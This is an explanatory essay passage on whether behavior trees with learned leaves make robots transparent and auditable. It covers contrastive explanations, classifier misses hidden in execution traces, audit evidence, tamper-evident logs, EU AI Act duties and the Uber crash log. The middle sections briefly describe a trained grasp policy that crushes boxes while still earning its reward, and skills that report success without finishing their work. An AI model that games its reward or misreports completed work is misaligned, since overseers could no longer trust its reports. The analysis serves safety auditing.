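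*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies a related kind of explanation for agents that use goal-plan trees. These trees break a goal down into subgoals and actions much as a behavior tree does, but without ticks. A full explanation of an action lists every goal, condition and preference that led to it. A contrastive explanation answers "Why X instead of F?" and includes only what is relevant to the choice between the two. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts. The contrastive explanation of why it didn't fetch a colleague's card has only two: its own card was available, and it prefers using its own. On 1,000 random trees, contrastive explanations stayed about the same length even as the full ones grew.

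Winikoff then showed people six decisions by a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none, and analyzed 104 responses. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who received full ones (for the pancake robot, the median ratings were 3.5 and 3.0 out of 5). But neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people who received no explanation. In two scenarios, people who got the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got none.

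One contrastive explanation covered only the choice between throwing a pancake to flip it and using a spatula, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that people liked it less because they hadn't expected the alternative. A system that lets users specify the alternative avoids this problem. His study measured trust and how well people felt they understood, not whether they could predict or diagnose anything, so it doesn't show whether contrastive explanations improve comprehension.

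### What the guarantee depends on

Every explanation the search returns is correct within the causal model, meaning that forcing the change in the model produces B. An explanation holds in the warehouse only if the model matches the robot and its surroundings.

The method assumes that leaves are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result. To determine what a leaf would have done, the program reruns it with different inputs. If a leaf behaves partly at random, the second result may differ by chance, and the program will wrongly attribute the difference to the changed inputs. In the memory exercise, the researchers avoided this by fixing the random numbers behind the simulated user's answers. Rerunning is also harder for actions than for conditions. Checking a distance again is trivial, but testing whether Grasp would have succeeded requires a simulator or a second attempt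 with the real arm.

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, propose a way to handle random components. They ask what would have happened if a user had worded a request differently to a language-model agent that controls a wireless network. Their method gives a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with high probability. For Grasp, the set might contain both success and failure, which would satisfy the guarantee, but the supervisor would learn nothing from it. Love, Andriella and Alenyà still list uncertainty as future work for behavior trees.

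The declared inputs and outputs must also be complete. Suppose the parcel robot asks for help because Grasp, on an earlier tick, left the gripper blocking the camera. The search can trace the request back to Grasp only if an engineer has declared that Grasp can change inView. Otherwise, the program will report that the parcel was out of view but won't connect this to the grasp. Declaring that every leaf may read and change everything would avoid such gaps, but it would make the search much larger.

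Mistakes in the environment model can also change the answer. When the worker stood in front of the camera, the program needed two changes to make ParcelVisible? succeed: moving the worker away and putting the parcel in view. In reality, moving the worker would also have put the parcel in view. The program presented one cause as two because the model had no arrow from the worker's position to inView. With that arrow, the search finds the single cause, but a reader can't tell from the program's original answer that the arrow is missing.

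The method does not yet support decorators or parallel nodes either, so it couldn't handle the smoothie robot's tree, which uses a decorator to retry failed actions.

### When a leaf reads camera images

The parcel robot's real PersonNear? is a neural network that takes camera images. Part of the method still works, because the rules for the control nodes don't depend on what is inside a leaf. The program can correctly report that Grasp did not run because PersonNear? returned success, however the network produced that result. If the network always returns the same result for the same image, it also meets the requirement to be deterministic. The program can then rerun it as often as necessary, but it's no longer clear what to change before each rerun.

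The network's actual inputs are pixel values. A color image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 of them, each typically with 255 other possible values. Trying every change to a single value would take about 235 million runs, or 27 days at a hundredth of a second per run, and quite possibly none of them would alter the result. If one did, the explanation might be that the robot would have gone on grasping if the blue value of a pixel near the left edge had been 20 instead of 143, which would be true of the network but wouldn't help the supervisor.

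The engineer could instead treat the whole image as one variable. Any picture that makes the network return failure would then count as an explanation, whether it shows an empty aisle or a clear sky. The supervisor would learn that the robot would have acted differently if it had seen something else, but not what in the original image made the difference.

The supervisor wants an answer about the worker, such as how far away they were, but the network doesn't receive a distance. To test a distance of 3 meters, the program would need a simulator or an image generator to produce a picture of the same scene with the worker that far away, without any other change that affects the network.

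If the causal model left out the network and applied the intended rule, success below 2 meters, it would be simpler, but its explanations would describe what the network is supposed to do rather than what it does. Suppose the network has actually learned to detect the high-visibility vests that everyone in the warehouse wears. "The worker was 1.5 meters away" would still sound right but would be the wrong reason, and people might not notice the error until the arm stopped for a vest hanging on a hook.

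The robot in the entrance hall had a camera too, and its causal model started from the output of a network that detects people's poses. The variables included each person's distance, whether they were looking at the robot, and the network's confidence in the detection. The robot's rules used these variables, so the explanations could be faithful from that point on, but they could not explain how the network produced the values. For example, the robot might tell someone that it "was not confident in my detection of Person A's skeleton," but it could not explain why its confidence was low.

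The model also had variables only for people the network had detected. If the parcel robot worked the same way and its network missed a crouching worker, the search would have no variable for that worker. A supervisor who asked why the arm had kept moving could not get an answer that included the worker.

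## What a learned leaf hides from the tree and its trace

Failing to detect the crouching worker is a problem even if nobody asks for an explanation. When PersonNear? misses them, the fallback moves on to the shelving branch, as the tree specifies, and the arm keeps moving. The control nodes that determine what the robot does if a person is near work correctly. The error is in the network's output, which determines whether a person counts as near.

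The fourth premise of the argument for transparency, however, is that the decisions that matter happen in the tree. Whether this is true depends on what someone wants to know about the robot.

### Three kinds of claim

The control nodes use only the statuses that the leaves return, so claims about the parcel robot fall into three groups, depending on how much they assume about the leaves:

- A structural claim is true whatever the leaves do. For example, the robot ticks Place only after Grasp has reported success. This follows from the rule for sequences, and it would still be true if someone replaced Grasp with a program that returned statuses at random.
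- A contract claim is true if certain leaves keep their contracts. A leaf contract states what must hold before a leaf runs and what the leaf guarantees when it reports success. "The gripper is holding a parcel whenever Place starts" is a contract claim, because it relies on Grasp reporting success only when it has a parcel.
- An internal claim is about what goes on inside a leaf. Two examples are that PersonNear? responds to people and not to high-visibility vests, and that Grasp never squeezes a parcel with more than 40 newtons of force.

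The warehouse requires the arm to be still when a person is within two meters. This rule is a contract claim, and it depends on PersonNear? returning the correct answer and Stop holding the arm still. For a condition like PersonNear?, the contract must cover both "yes" and "no" answers, because the robot acts on both.

The diagram and the exact rules of the software library are enough to prove a structural claim before the robot moves. An execution trace can confirm that the software followed those rules on a particular day. Contract claims and internal claims need other evidence, with a few exceptions. For example, a trace with timestamps is enough to check a contract that says Grasp finishes within 30 seconds.

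A trace can also contain a contradiction, which proves that some leaf is wrong but doesn't by itself show which one. In one of *BT-Agent*'s simulated tasks, two skills that process camera images disagreed about whether a wallet was visible in the same picture, and the robot repeatedly failed to photograph the wallet. If both skills had made the same mistake, there would have been no contradiction.

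### The same-trace argument

Reading the tree and trace more carefully can't recover what they leave out. Suppose two systems have the same tree and produce the same trace, but only one of them has a certain property. Someone who sees only the tree and the trace has the same evidence about both systems, so any method they use to check for the property will give the same answer for both, and one of those answers will be wrong.

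In symbols, let E(s) be the tree and trace of system s, and let P(s) be true if the system has the property:

```
Suppose  E(s₁) = E(s₂)  but  P(s₁) ≠ P(s₂).
Then     g(E(s₁)) = g(E(s₂))  for every method g,
so       g is wrong about s₁ or about s₂.
```

The method g could be an experienced engineer, a checklist or a language model. A longer trace helps only if the two systems eventually behave differently in a way that changes a status. The argument doesn't apply to structural claims, because two systems with the same tree and the same rules can't differ on them.

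The proof is only about certainty, so an inspector can still make estimates. If PersonNear? missed 2% of people in earlier tests, an inspector can estimate how many it missed last week, but that estimate comes from the tests, not the trace. The proof also shows that evidence can tell the two systems apart only if it differs between them, as a video recording might, or shows that one of them can't exist.

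### Ten wrong entries in 9,510

Suppose the parcel robot runs for 10,000 ticks, and a person is within two meters during 500 of them. PersonNear? misses 2% of these and never raises a false alarm:

| | PersonNear? returns success | PersonNear? returns failure |
|---|---|---|
| A person is within two meters | 490 | 10 |
| Nobody is that close | 0 | 9,500 |
| Entries in the trace | 490 | 9,510 |

The trace contains only the bottom row. It has 9,510 identical "no person" entries, and nothing marks the 10 that are wrong. After each of these errors, the robot went on to check for a parcel as usual. Overall, 99.9% of the classifier's outputs were correct, but that figure includes thousands of easy cases where nobody was around.

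A second warehouse could have a perfect classifier and a person nearby during only 490 ticks. In a third, a person could be nearby during 980 ticks, and the classifier could miss the person in half of those ticks. The classifier misses a person in 10 ticks in the first warehouse, none in the second and 490 in the third. If the answers come in the same order, all three robots produce the same trace, so an inspector can't tell from it which warehouse the robot is in.

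If the robot ticks ten times a second, an isolated miss looks in the trace like a person who vanished for a tenth of a second and then came back. An inspector might reasonably suspect the classifier, although the person could also have been standing right at the two-meter line. But the misses could all come from one worker who crouched beside the table for a second. If the classifier never detected that worker, the trace would look as if nobody had come.

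Checking a sample of entries against video would provide the missing evidence, but rare errors are hard to find this way. An inspector who picked 300 of the "no person" entries at random would have about a 27% chance of including any of the ten errors.

### Two ways to grip a parcel

PersonNear? broke its contract in the first warehouse. A leaf can also keep its contract and still do damage.

Suppose an engineer tests two trained policies for Grasp on the same 200 parcels. Both lift the same 190 parcels and take the same number of ticks, but one presses just hard enough to hold a box, while the other presses four times as hard and crushes some of the boxes. Grasp reports success when a sensor registers that the parcel has left the table, so the two traces are identical. With either policy, Place then puts the lifted parcel on the shelf, and the robot does not ask for help.

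The contract requires the gripper to be holding a parcel when Grasp reports success. Both policies satisfy it, so even proving that Grasp meets its contract would not reveal the crushed boxes. Someone would first have to think of adding a force limit. Splitting Grasp into Approach, CloseGripper and Lift wouldn't distinguish the policies either, since both complete all three steps.

Training can easily produce the damaging policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to maximize reward. If training rewards every lifted parcel and doesn't penalize damage, the gentle grip and the crushing grip earn the same reward for each lift. The crushing grip might even earn more overall if it drops fewer parcels.

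### Names and functions

A reader who sees the word "Grasp" probably pictures the gentle version. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized such names in 1976, calling words like UNDERSTAND and GOAL "wishful mnemonics" when researchers used them to name parts of their programs. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), that a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. Paine (2009), in a blog post that shares the title of McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that such names describe what the programmer wants the program to do, not what it does.

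Here is the parcel tree after McDermott's treatment:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── G1?
│   └── G2
├── Sequence
│   ├── G3?
│   ├── G4
│   └── G5
└── G6
```

Every structural claim still holds after the renaming. A reader can still see that the robot ticks G5 only after G4 has reported success, and that G1? can interrupt G4. But the rule about people can no longer be stated in terms of the tree, because only a name connected the tree with people. A claim is therefore structural only if it makes sense, and can still be proved, with meaningless names on the leaves.

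Names can mislead in ordinary code too. *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games* (Liu, Cann and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree for a character in a shooting game. One of its conditions, called Healthy, indicates "whether an agent has or recently had less than half its health", according to the paper. That is nearly the opposite of the name, and it also depends on the past. The description may just be badly worded, which a programmer can check by reading a few lines of code.

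A trained leaf has no such lines to read, and its name usually comes from its training goal. The Combat leaf in the same game is a policy rewarded for hitting and killing an opponent. During training, both characters could turn but not move from their positions. In the real game they run around, and a reader can't tell from the name "Combat" that the policy was never trained for this.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two meanings of transparency that are easy to confuse here. A model is simulatable if a person can take its input and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation.

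The parcel tree is simulatable if its inputs are the statuses of the leaves, since anyone who knows the rules can work out the next action in seconds. If the input is a camera image, the reader would also have to calculate the output of PersonNear? by hand, which is infeasible.

The tree looks decomposable as well, because every leaf has a plain English label. Lipton's example of a decomposable part is a decision tree node that covers all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. That label fully describes the node, which compares a measurement with a number. "PersonNear?" looks like the same kind of label, but it describes what the engineers wanted the network to detect. Lipton adds that the inputs must themselves be interpretable, which rules out some models with anonymous features. Readers can tell that they don't know what an anonymous feature means, but nothing in a learned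 leaf's familiar name shows them that they don't know what the network detects.

### What builders of hybrid systems claim and test

Liu and colleagues, who work at the chip maker AMD, present their game character as combining the abilities of reinforcement learning with "the interpretability of BTs". The tree chooses between skills such as fleeing, hiding and shooting, based on facts such as the distance to the opponent and the remaining ammunition. They built one version with hand-written leaves and another with trained policies, using the same tree for both. They also trained a single network to play the whole game without a tree. Against an aggressive opponent with unlimited ammunition, the results were:

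| Character | Win rate | Average length in steps | Average damage dealt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with hand-written leaves | 0.59 | 1,840 | 170 |
| Same tree with learned leaves | 0.53 | 3,969 | 150 |
| Single network without a tree | 0.41 | 3,837 | 138 |

Replacing the leaves made the fights more than twice as long and more varied in length, although the diagram stayed the same. To keep the two sets of leaves similar, the criteria for the hand-written Flee and Hide leaves were matched as closely as possible to the training rewards. The traces probably differed, so this does not illustrate the same-trace argument. It does show that a reader who had learned what to expect from the first character could be quite wrong about the second.

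That may be good for a game, because players get bored with repetitive opponents. Liu and colleagues measured wins, length, damage and the game's frame rate, but they did not test interpretability.

In *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning* (Wake, Kanehira and colleagues, 2025), the learned parts are conditions. GPT-4o, a model that takes both text and images, writes a tree for a café robot. Some of the tree's conditions are phrases such as "cup contains liquid". When the robot reaches one of these conditions, the system sends the phrase and a camera image to GPT-4o, which answers yes or no.

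The group tested this with two cups, one containing coffee and one empty. The robot had to pour out any liquid before throwing the cups away. The results over ten trials were:

| Criterion | Trials that met it |
|---|---|
| The tree was valid | 10 |
| The robot removed all the cups from the table | 10 |
| The robot treated full and empty cups correctly | 8 |
| All the cups ended up in the trash | 10 |

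In both failures, GPT-4o mistook a coffee stain in the empty cup for liquid, so the robot tried to pour it out. The valid trees did not prevent this. A check of the final result would have missed the error because the cups still ended up in the trash, and in a trace the wrong "yes" would look the same as a correct one.

The café tree also leaves out details that affect the robot's behavior. Besides the phrase in the diagram, the full instruction to GPT-4o tells the model, for example, that it is helping visually impaired users and that it is "a five-time world champion in this game". The leaf called PickUp stands for nine smaller steps, one of which checks whether the robot has found the object. Wake and colleagues recommend such broad actions because too much detail can make a tree harder to debug by eye. They say their editor, which displays the tree and lets people change it, improves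 safety and transparency. They tested whether the robot did its job, but not whether the display helped anyone understand it or find a mistake.

Other publications treat interpretability as a known property of trees. *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics* (2025), which uses vision-language models, cites earlier work in its background section to say that behavior trees provide "interpretable and scalable task execution" and simplify debugging. Chekam and colleagues, who put "Interpretable" in their title, connect each node of their tree to a behavior module that contains its own execution logic. The diagram therefore shows when a module runs, but not the logic inside it.

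*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent, not a behavior tree, calls large robot models (vision-language-action policies) as skills. Each skill has a typed contract, and the system checks the policies' progress at each step. In preliminary tests on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated household activities, policies could perform a skill competently from a saved starting point but less reliably from the state in which the previous skill ended.

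The same could happen to the parcel robot. Suppose Grasp picks up a box by one corner and reports success. This satisfies its contract, because the parcel is in the gripper. But the engineer who wrote the code for Place assumed that the gripper would hold each box in the middle, so the robot drops this one, even though each leaf might have passed its own tests.

*BT-Agent*'s experiments give a rough idea of how much a task's success can depend on what happens inside the skills. The paper tests 39 tasks in two versions with the same instructions and the same set of skills. In the text version, stored records determine what a skill can see or reach. In the simulator, the robot has to interpret camera images and move through a home. Four language-model agent designs attempted each task three times in each version. Of the 293 attempts that succeeded in text, 168, or 57%, also succeeded in the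 simulator. Another 20 succeeded only in the simulator. Not all of the difference comes from perception and movement, because the language models sometimes made different decisions in the two versions.

### Finding and containing faults

Defenders of behavior trees can accept all this and still reasonably reply that the tree shows which component to inspect and limits when each component can act. If a single network controlled the whole parcel robot, an inspector would have nothing smaller to examine. With the tree, an inspector who knows when the arm moved beside a worker can look up that tick, see that PersonNear? returned failure, and go straight to the classifier. The inspector doesn't need to suspect Grasp, which ran only because of that result.

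The evidence that trees can limit a component is fairly strong. In *BT-Agent*, a language model chooses among skills, each with guards, which are conditions the tree rechecks at every tick. A skill continues only while all its guards pass, and the language model can't turn them off. This limit comes from the tree's structure, so it holds however badly the model chooses. *BT-Agent* tested this on a four-legged robot, interrupting it nine times while it was moving. The commanded speed fell to zero after a median of 19 milliseconds, whereas the language model took more than three seconds to choose its next action in the trials with interruptions and timeouts. The robot itself took longer to stop, and that delay depends on the controller that moves its legs.

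Those guards check conditions that ordinary code can test reliably, such as elapsed time or whether an operator has canceled the task. In the parcel robot, the guard PersonNear? is itself a trained network, so it restricts Grasp only when it detects the person. A hand-written time limit would restrict Grasp whatever the policy had learned, provided that Grasp halts when its ticks stop.

The evidence on finding faults is thinner, and little of it concerns people. Wake and colleagues traced both of their failures to GPT-4o by looking at the camera image, which clearly showed an empty cup. The named condition made it easy to tell which judgment had gone wrong. In *BT-Agent*, the language model normally receives details of a failure, such as which guard or leaf failed. When it received only the skill's name and status, success rates fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on model size. Information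 from inside a tree can therefore help a language model recover from failures, but the experiment did not measure whether it helps a person find the cause of a failure.

In the survey by Ghzouli and colleagues, users of the two most popular libraries reported limited support for debugging, and one user found BehaviorTree.CPP hard to debug outside its development mode. No one seems to have published an experiment comparing how well people find the faulty part of a hybrid system with and without access to its tree.

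Even if the tree helps with that search, someone has to know that a search is needed. The café robot's mistakes were easy to notice because it visibly tried to empty an empty cup. *BT-Agent* deliberately includes faults where a skill reports success without finishing its work, such as arriving at the wrong viewpoint. Its real robot also made a less obvious, unplanned mistake. It found and photographed a display of clocks as instructed, but misread the small clock faces and reported the wrong time. Someone reading only a list of completed skills would have no reason to check the photograph.

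The tree can also point an inspector to the wrong leaf. When the parcel robot drops the box it picked up by one corner, the trace shows that Grasp succeeded and Place failed. An inspector would naturally start with Place, although changing Grasp might be the better repair. People made a similar mistake in the experiment with the empty screw bin, where naming the failed detection step led half of them to blame the detector.

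Finding the right leaf is useful only if the inspector can then learn something from it. Research on how to inspect large robot policies has barely started. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) presents the first attempt to examine them with techniques developed for interpreting language models. It reports that much of a policy's internal activity corresponded to recognizable concepts, and that a concept such as "slow" had a causal effect on how the arm moved. These results are promising, but much more would be needed to establish that Grasp will never crush a box.

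A smaller learned component can be easier to diagnose if its designers make it report more than a status. *ConceptTree* (2026) puts a layer of named concepts between the robot's observations and a decision tree that chooses the next skill. When the robot made a wrong decision, the researchers could trace it to a particular concept and correct it there. The concepts' training depends on labels from a vision-language model, which may be unreliable for subtle visual details, perhaps including a stain in a coffee cup. The concept names are then open to McDermott's objection, as the leaf names are.

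### How much the readable part decides

The fourth premise could be a matter of degree, so it is tempting to measure how much of a system's behavior its readable part determines. Research on hybrid prediction models has such a measure. These models combine a simple, readable model with a black box, and each input goes to one or the other. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) defines transparency as the share of the data that the readable part processes:

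```
transparency = inputs handled by the readable model / all inputs
```

The score is the share of cases the readable part handles, so a purely readable model scores 1 and a black box scores 0. If the readable part handles 7,000 of 10,000 loan applications, the score is 0.7, and the predictions for those 7,000 applicants are based entirely on the readable rules. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) uses the same ratio to measure how much accuracy a designer has to give up for more transparency.

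The measure doesn't transfer well to behavior trees, because the readable and the learned parts usually work on the same tick. Suppose Grasp is the running action in 6,000 of the parcel robot's 10,000 ticks. There are at least three ways to calculate the score:

| What counts as readable | Score |
|---|---|
| Ticks in which the control nodes chose the action | 100% |
| Ticks in which a hand-written action was running | 40% |
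| Ticks in which no learned leaf could affect the choice of action | 0% |

The last score is zero because PersonNear? runs first on every tick. An engineer could raise the score by deleting the check for people, which would make the system more dangerous. The robot would then ask for help whenever no parcel was visible, without running any network, and those ticks would count as readable.

A percentage also gives every tick the same weight, although the ten ticks in which the classifier missed a person matter far more than thousands in an empty warehouse. Listing the leaves whose contracts each requirement relies on is more useful. The requirement that Place must never start before Grasp has returned success relies on none. The rule that the arm must be still near people relies on four leaves, two of which are trained networks. PersonNear? has to return the correct result, Stop has to hold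 the arm still, and Grasp and Place have to halt promptly when they stop receiving ticks.

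## What an audit needs and how much of it the tree supplies

If the warehouse wants to know whether the arm stayed still whenever people were near it last month, it needs an audit. In an audit, someone independent of the robot's makers and operators compares evidence with a stated requirement and finds that the robot met the requirement, that it broke it, or that the evidence isn't enough to tell. Another competent person with the same evidence should be able to reach the same finding, so the auditor has to record what evidence they used and how they reached the finding from it.

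An explanation given to a user has a different purpose from an audit. If the arm stops and a supervisor asks why, a true answer might be that a worker came within two meters. That answer doesn't settle whether the robot complied, because the arm might have taken four seconds to stop. A video of the arm moving beside a worker can establish a violation even if nobody knows why it kept moving. Users also ask only about what they notice. If the robot fails to detect a worker and nothing bad happens, probably nobody will ask about it, but an audit still has to cover it.

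The engineering standard IEEE 7001 separates these needs. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes its draft, which rates transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The user of a care robot may need only a simple answer to "Why did you do that?" A certifier needs, at the lowest level, documents on how the maker tested the system. Higher levels may require the source code, everything needed to reproduce the tests, and details of where the training data came from. An investigator needs a record of the events before an accident and, ideally, of the robot's internal decisions.

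The final standard (IEEE, 2021) is meant to make transparency measurable and testable. In the draft, an assessor awards a level if the system demonstrably has the property that level requires. A high score therefore means that evidence is available, whether or not it is favorable. The parcel robot could reach the top level for investigators even if the evidence showed that it had moved its arm beside people.

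### The evidence an auditor needs

The requirement "The arm must be still whenever a person is within two meters" is too vague to audit. It doesn't define "still" or specify which part of the robot to measure from. It is also impossible to meet literally, because no arm can stop at the instant someone crosses the line. If the tree ticks ten times a second, a tenth of a second may pass before PersonNear? runs, and the motors then need time to stop. An auditable version might give the arm half a second to stop and count any speed below one centimeter per second as still.

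The auditor then needs evidence about the robot and its surroundings, and the tree supplies only some of it:

| Evidence | Purpose | What the tree and its usual tools supply |
|---|---|---|
| Precise requirement | To define a violation | Nothing, though a leaf's name may resemble it |
| Exact tree, library version and node settings | To work out what should have happened | The tree file, without proof that the robot was running it |
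| Complete, unaltered trace | To see which leaves ran and what they returned | The statuses, often without protection against gaps or changes |
| Version of each trained model | To examine the right network | The name of the leaf |
| Inputs to each model | To see what the network had to work with | Nothing, unless engineers record them separately |
| Raw outputs of each model | To see how the network reached a status | Only the final status |
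| Means of rerunning the case | To check the record and test alternatives | The control logic |
| Independent measurements of people and the arm | To check the leaves against the world | Nothing |

A tree makes it unusually easy to check whether the leaves ran in the order it specifies. An auditor can take the recorded status of each leaf, apply the rules for the control nodes, and work out which leaf should have run next. If the trace shows a different leaf, the software has a fault, the auditor has the wrong tree, or someone has altered the record. A computer could check a month of ticks this way, and a second auditor would get the same result. An auditor can't run a comparable check on a robot controlled by a single network.

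That check takes every status as given, so the auditor needs other evidence to tell whether PersonNear? was right. Suppose the network produces a score between 0 and 1, and the leaf returns success at 0.5 or above. Scores of 0.49 and 0.02 both appear in the trace as "failure." If a worker was standing there, a score of 0.49 suggests that the threshold was slightly too high, while 0.02 suggests that the network didn't recognize the worker at all.

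The auditor also has to know which network produced the score. If an engineer installs a retrained version on a Tuesday, the traces from Monday and Wednesday will refer to two different classifiers by the same name, and the diagram won't change. The engineer can easily fix this by logging a hash of the network's file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does.

Inputs take much more storage than statuses. An uncompressed color image of 640 by 480 pixels takes up about 0.9 megabytes, so ten a second add up to 33 gigabytes an hour, while the statuses for the same hour fit in a few megabytes. Compression narrows the gap, but an operator will probably still want to save images only when something happens, such as when the PersonNear? output changes. If the network misses a worker completely, the output doesn't change, and the robot discards the images that would have revealed the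 miss. Saving images at random times avoids this bias, as does triggering the recording with a separate sensor, such as a pressure mat on the floor.

An auditor who has the image, the network and the surrounding software can run PersonNear? again. If the score matches the recorded one, the record is at least consistent. Rerunning an action such as Grasp requires a simulator or a real arm, because the recorded images no longer apply once the arm moves differently.

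### What robot logs contain in practice

*The accountability gap in ROS2*, a 2026 discussion on the Open Robotics forum, gives an impression of current practice from a handful of developers, several of whom were promoting their own tools. The opening poster argues that the standard recorder, ros2 bag, captures what a robot did by saving the messages its programs exchange, but that people almost always reconstruct the reasons by hand. When a behavior tree node runs, the log records which node it was. According to the poster, the log doesn't record which safety rule permitted the action or, in Nav2, which version of the policy was behind the node.

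One person replied that engineers already have widely used tools for tracing requirements through a design. They didn't think a log file and a spreadsheet were a good or scalable way to handle an audit, but called the approach "not wrong." The opening poster then narrowed the complaint to a case where a mobile robot hits a pedestrian, and a safety officer asks which policy was running, which rule fired, and how anyone can prove that neither has changed since. The officer can rely on a log file and a spreadsheet for the answers only if they trust the operator.

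Another user traces faults with Groot, the tree editor and viewer, and messages printed to the console. This worked for their project, and it may be all a developer needs while the robot is in front of them. But unless someone saves the output, an outsider will have nothing to examine months later.

Several participants were building records that reveal tampering. In a typical design, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who holds the signing key could still rebuild the whole chain, and that person may well work for the company under audit. Some designs therefore also send hashes to an outside timestamping service so that a later rewrite can be detected.

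The developer of one such tool, Quaill, tested it with real ROS 2 recording software and a simulated robot. All 1,694 links in the chain matched messages in the recording. When the system ran without Quaill's own recording nodes, as the developer says operators' systems do today, the checker reported the integrity of the record as "NOT ASSESSABLE." In another test, the recorder stopped before saving its first block of data and left an empty file. An accident that cuts a robot's power could destroy evidence in the same way.

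Even a perfect chain proves only that nobody has changed the record. If PersonNear? returned failure with a worker beside the arm, the chain preserves that wrong answer. The same limit applies to a proposal in the thread for recording why a safety layer overrode a command. In its example, the planner requested a speed of 0.8, the guard reduced it to zero, and the record gives wheel slip as the main cause. This is much more informative than "stopped," but the cause is still the guard's diagnosis.

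A tree can help organize this data. Han, Williams and Yanco (2022), in *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay*, explain that ordinary recording files are hard to search because related data in different files are not linked. They added code around control nodes to start recording when a chosen behavior begins and stop when it ends, and they stored the messages in a database. An auditor could use the same approach to retrieve the data for a single grasp.

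Their robot can also act out what it did. In one case, it picked up a torn piece of wood that it had mistaken for a gearbox part. During the replay, it repeated the arm movements and projected a green patch onto the table to mark the object it had grasped. In an experiment with 665 people, combining movement, projection and speech worked best overall for helping them infer what had happened.

This replay repeats recorded commands and detections without running the detector again, so it can show that the robot mistook the wood for a part but not why. The system can record any ROS message, so engineers could add the camera images, but an auditor would also need the exact version of the detector. In a physical replay of a drive, the robot stopped a few centimeters from its original position, and Han and colleagues warn that such drift could leave the gripper above the wrong compartment in the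 next step.

### What the law will require

Three articles of the EU's AI Act concern this kind of evidence. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret their output, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee them effectively while they are in use.

The duties in Articles 12 and 14 don't apply to high-risk autonomous systems yet, although the opening poster in the ROS 2 discussion writes that the articles are already in force for them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in the products covered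 by Annex I.

The rules for industrial robots will differ because the same regulation moved machinery into a section of Annex I where Articles 12 to 14 don't apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements that reflect those articles to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by August 2, 2028. Technical standards for AI under that regulation don't exist yet. Its essential health and safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a guide from EUROGIP, a French organization concerned with workplace accidents.

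The European Union also revised the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. PersonNear? would fit this definition, although high-risk status depends on further conditions. The definition concerns a component's purpose and the effects of its failure, so putting a readable tree around PersonNear? doesn't change whether it qualifies.

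An execution trace records events automatically, so it could form part of the logs that Article 12 requires. It could also help with oversight if an operator can see which branch is running. But a trace that meets a logging duty may still be inadequate for a particular audit, because the evidence an auditor needs depends on the requirement being audited.

### What more access allows an auditor to establish

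An audit also depends on what the robot's maker lets the auditor examine. Suppose the auditor can send images to PersonNear? and see its answers, but can't examine the network itself. If it detects the person in each of 300 independent test images, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of people in images of that kind, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 images without a miss. If nobody in the test images is crouching, the result provides no assurance about workers who crouch.

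An auditor who has the network's file can confirm that the robot uses the version that was tested. They can also calculate which parts of an image influenced an answer and search for images that produce errors, although this might not give them a general understanding of the network. The training data could provide a simpler clue, such as having no examples of crouching people.

Legal powers of access vary. Under European Union law, the European Commission's AI Office can now appoint independent auditors for the AI systems it supervises itself, and can order the operators of those systems to provide access and explanations and to keep relevant data. The wording doesn't specify whether "access" includes a network's internal parameters or only the chance to test it.

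According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, investigators of driverless car accidents have often relied on recorder data that companies shared voluntarily, and the data showed what had gone wrong but not why.

### The 2018 Uber crash

One such investigation shows what each kind of evidence can contribute. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Its software fed a classifier's output into written rules, though there is no sign that it used a behavior tree.

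The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported its findings in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigations look for causes and don't assign fault, so this was not an audit against a single requirement, but it needed much the same evidence. The log contained the following labels and predictions for the woman:

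| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
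| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

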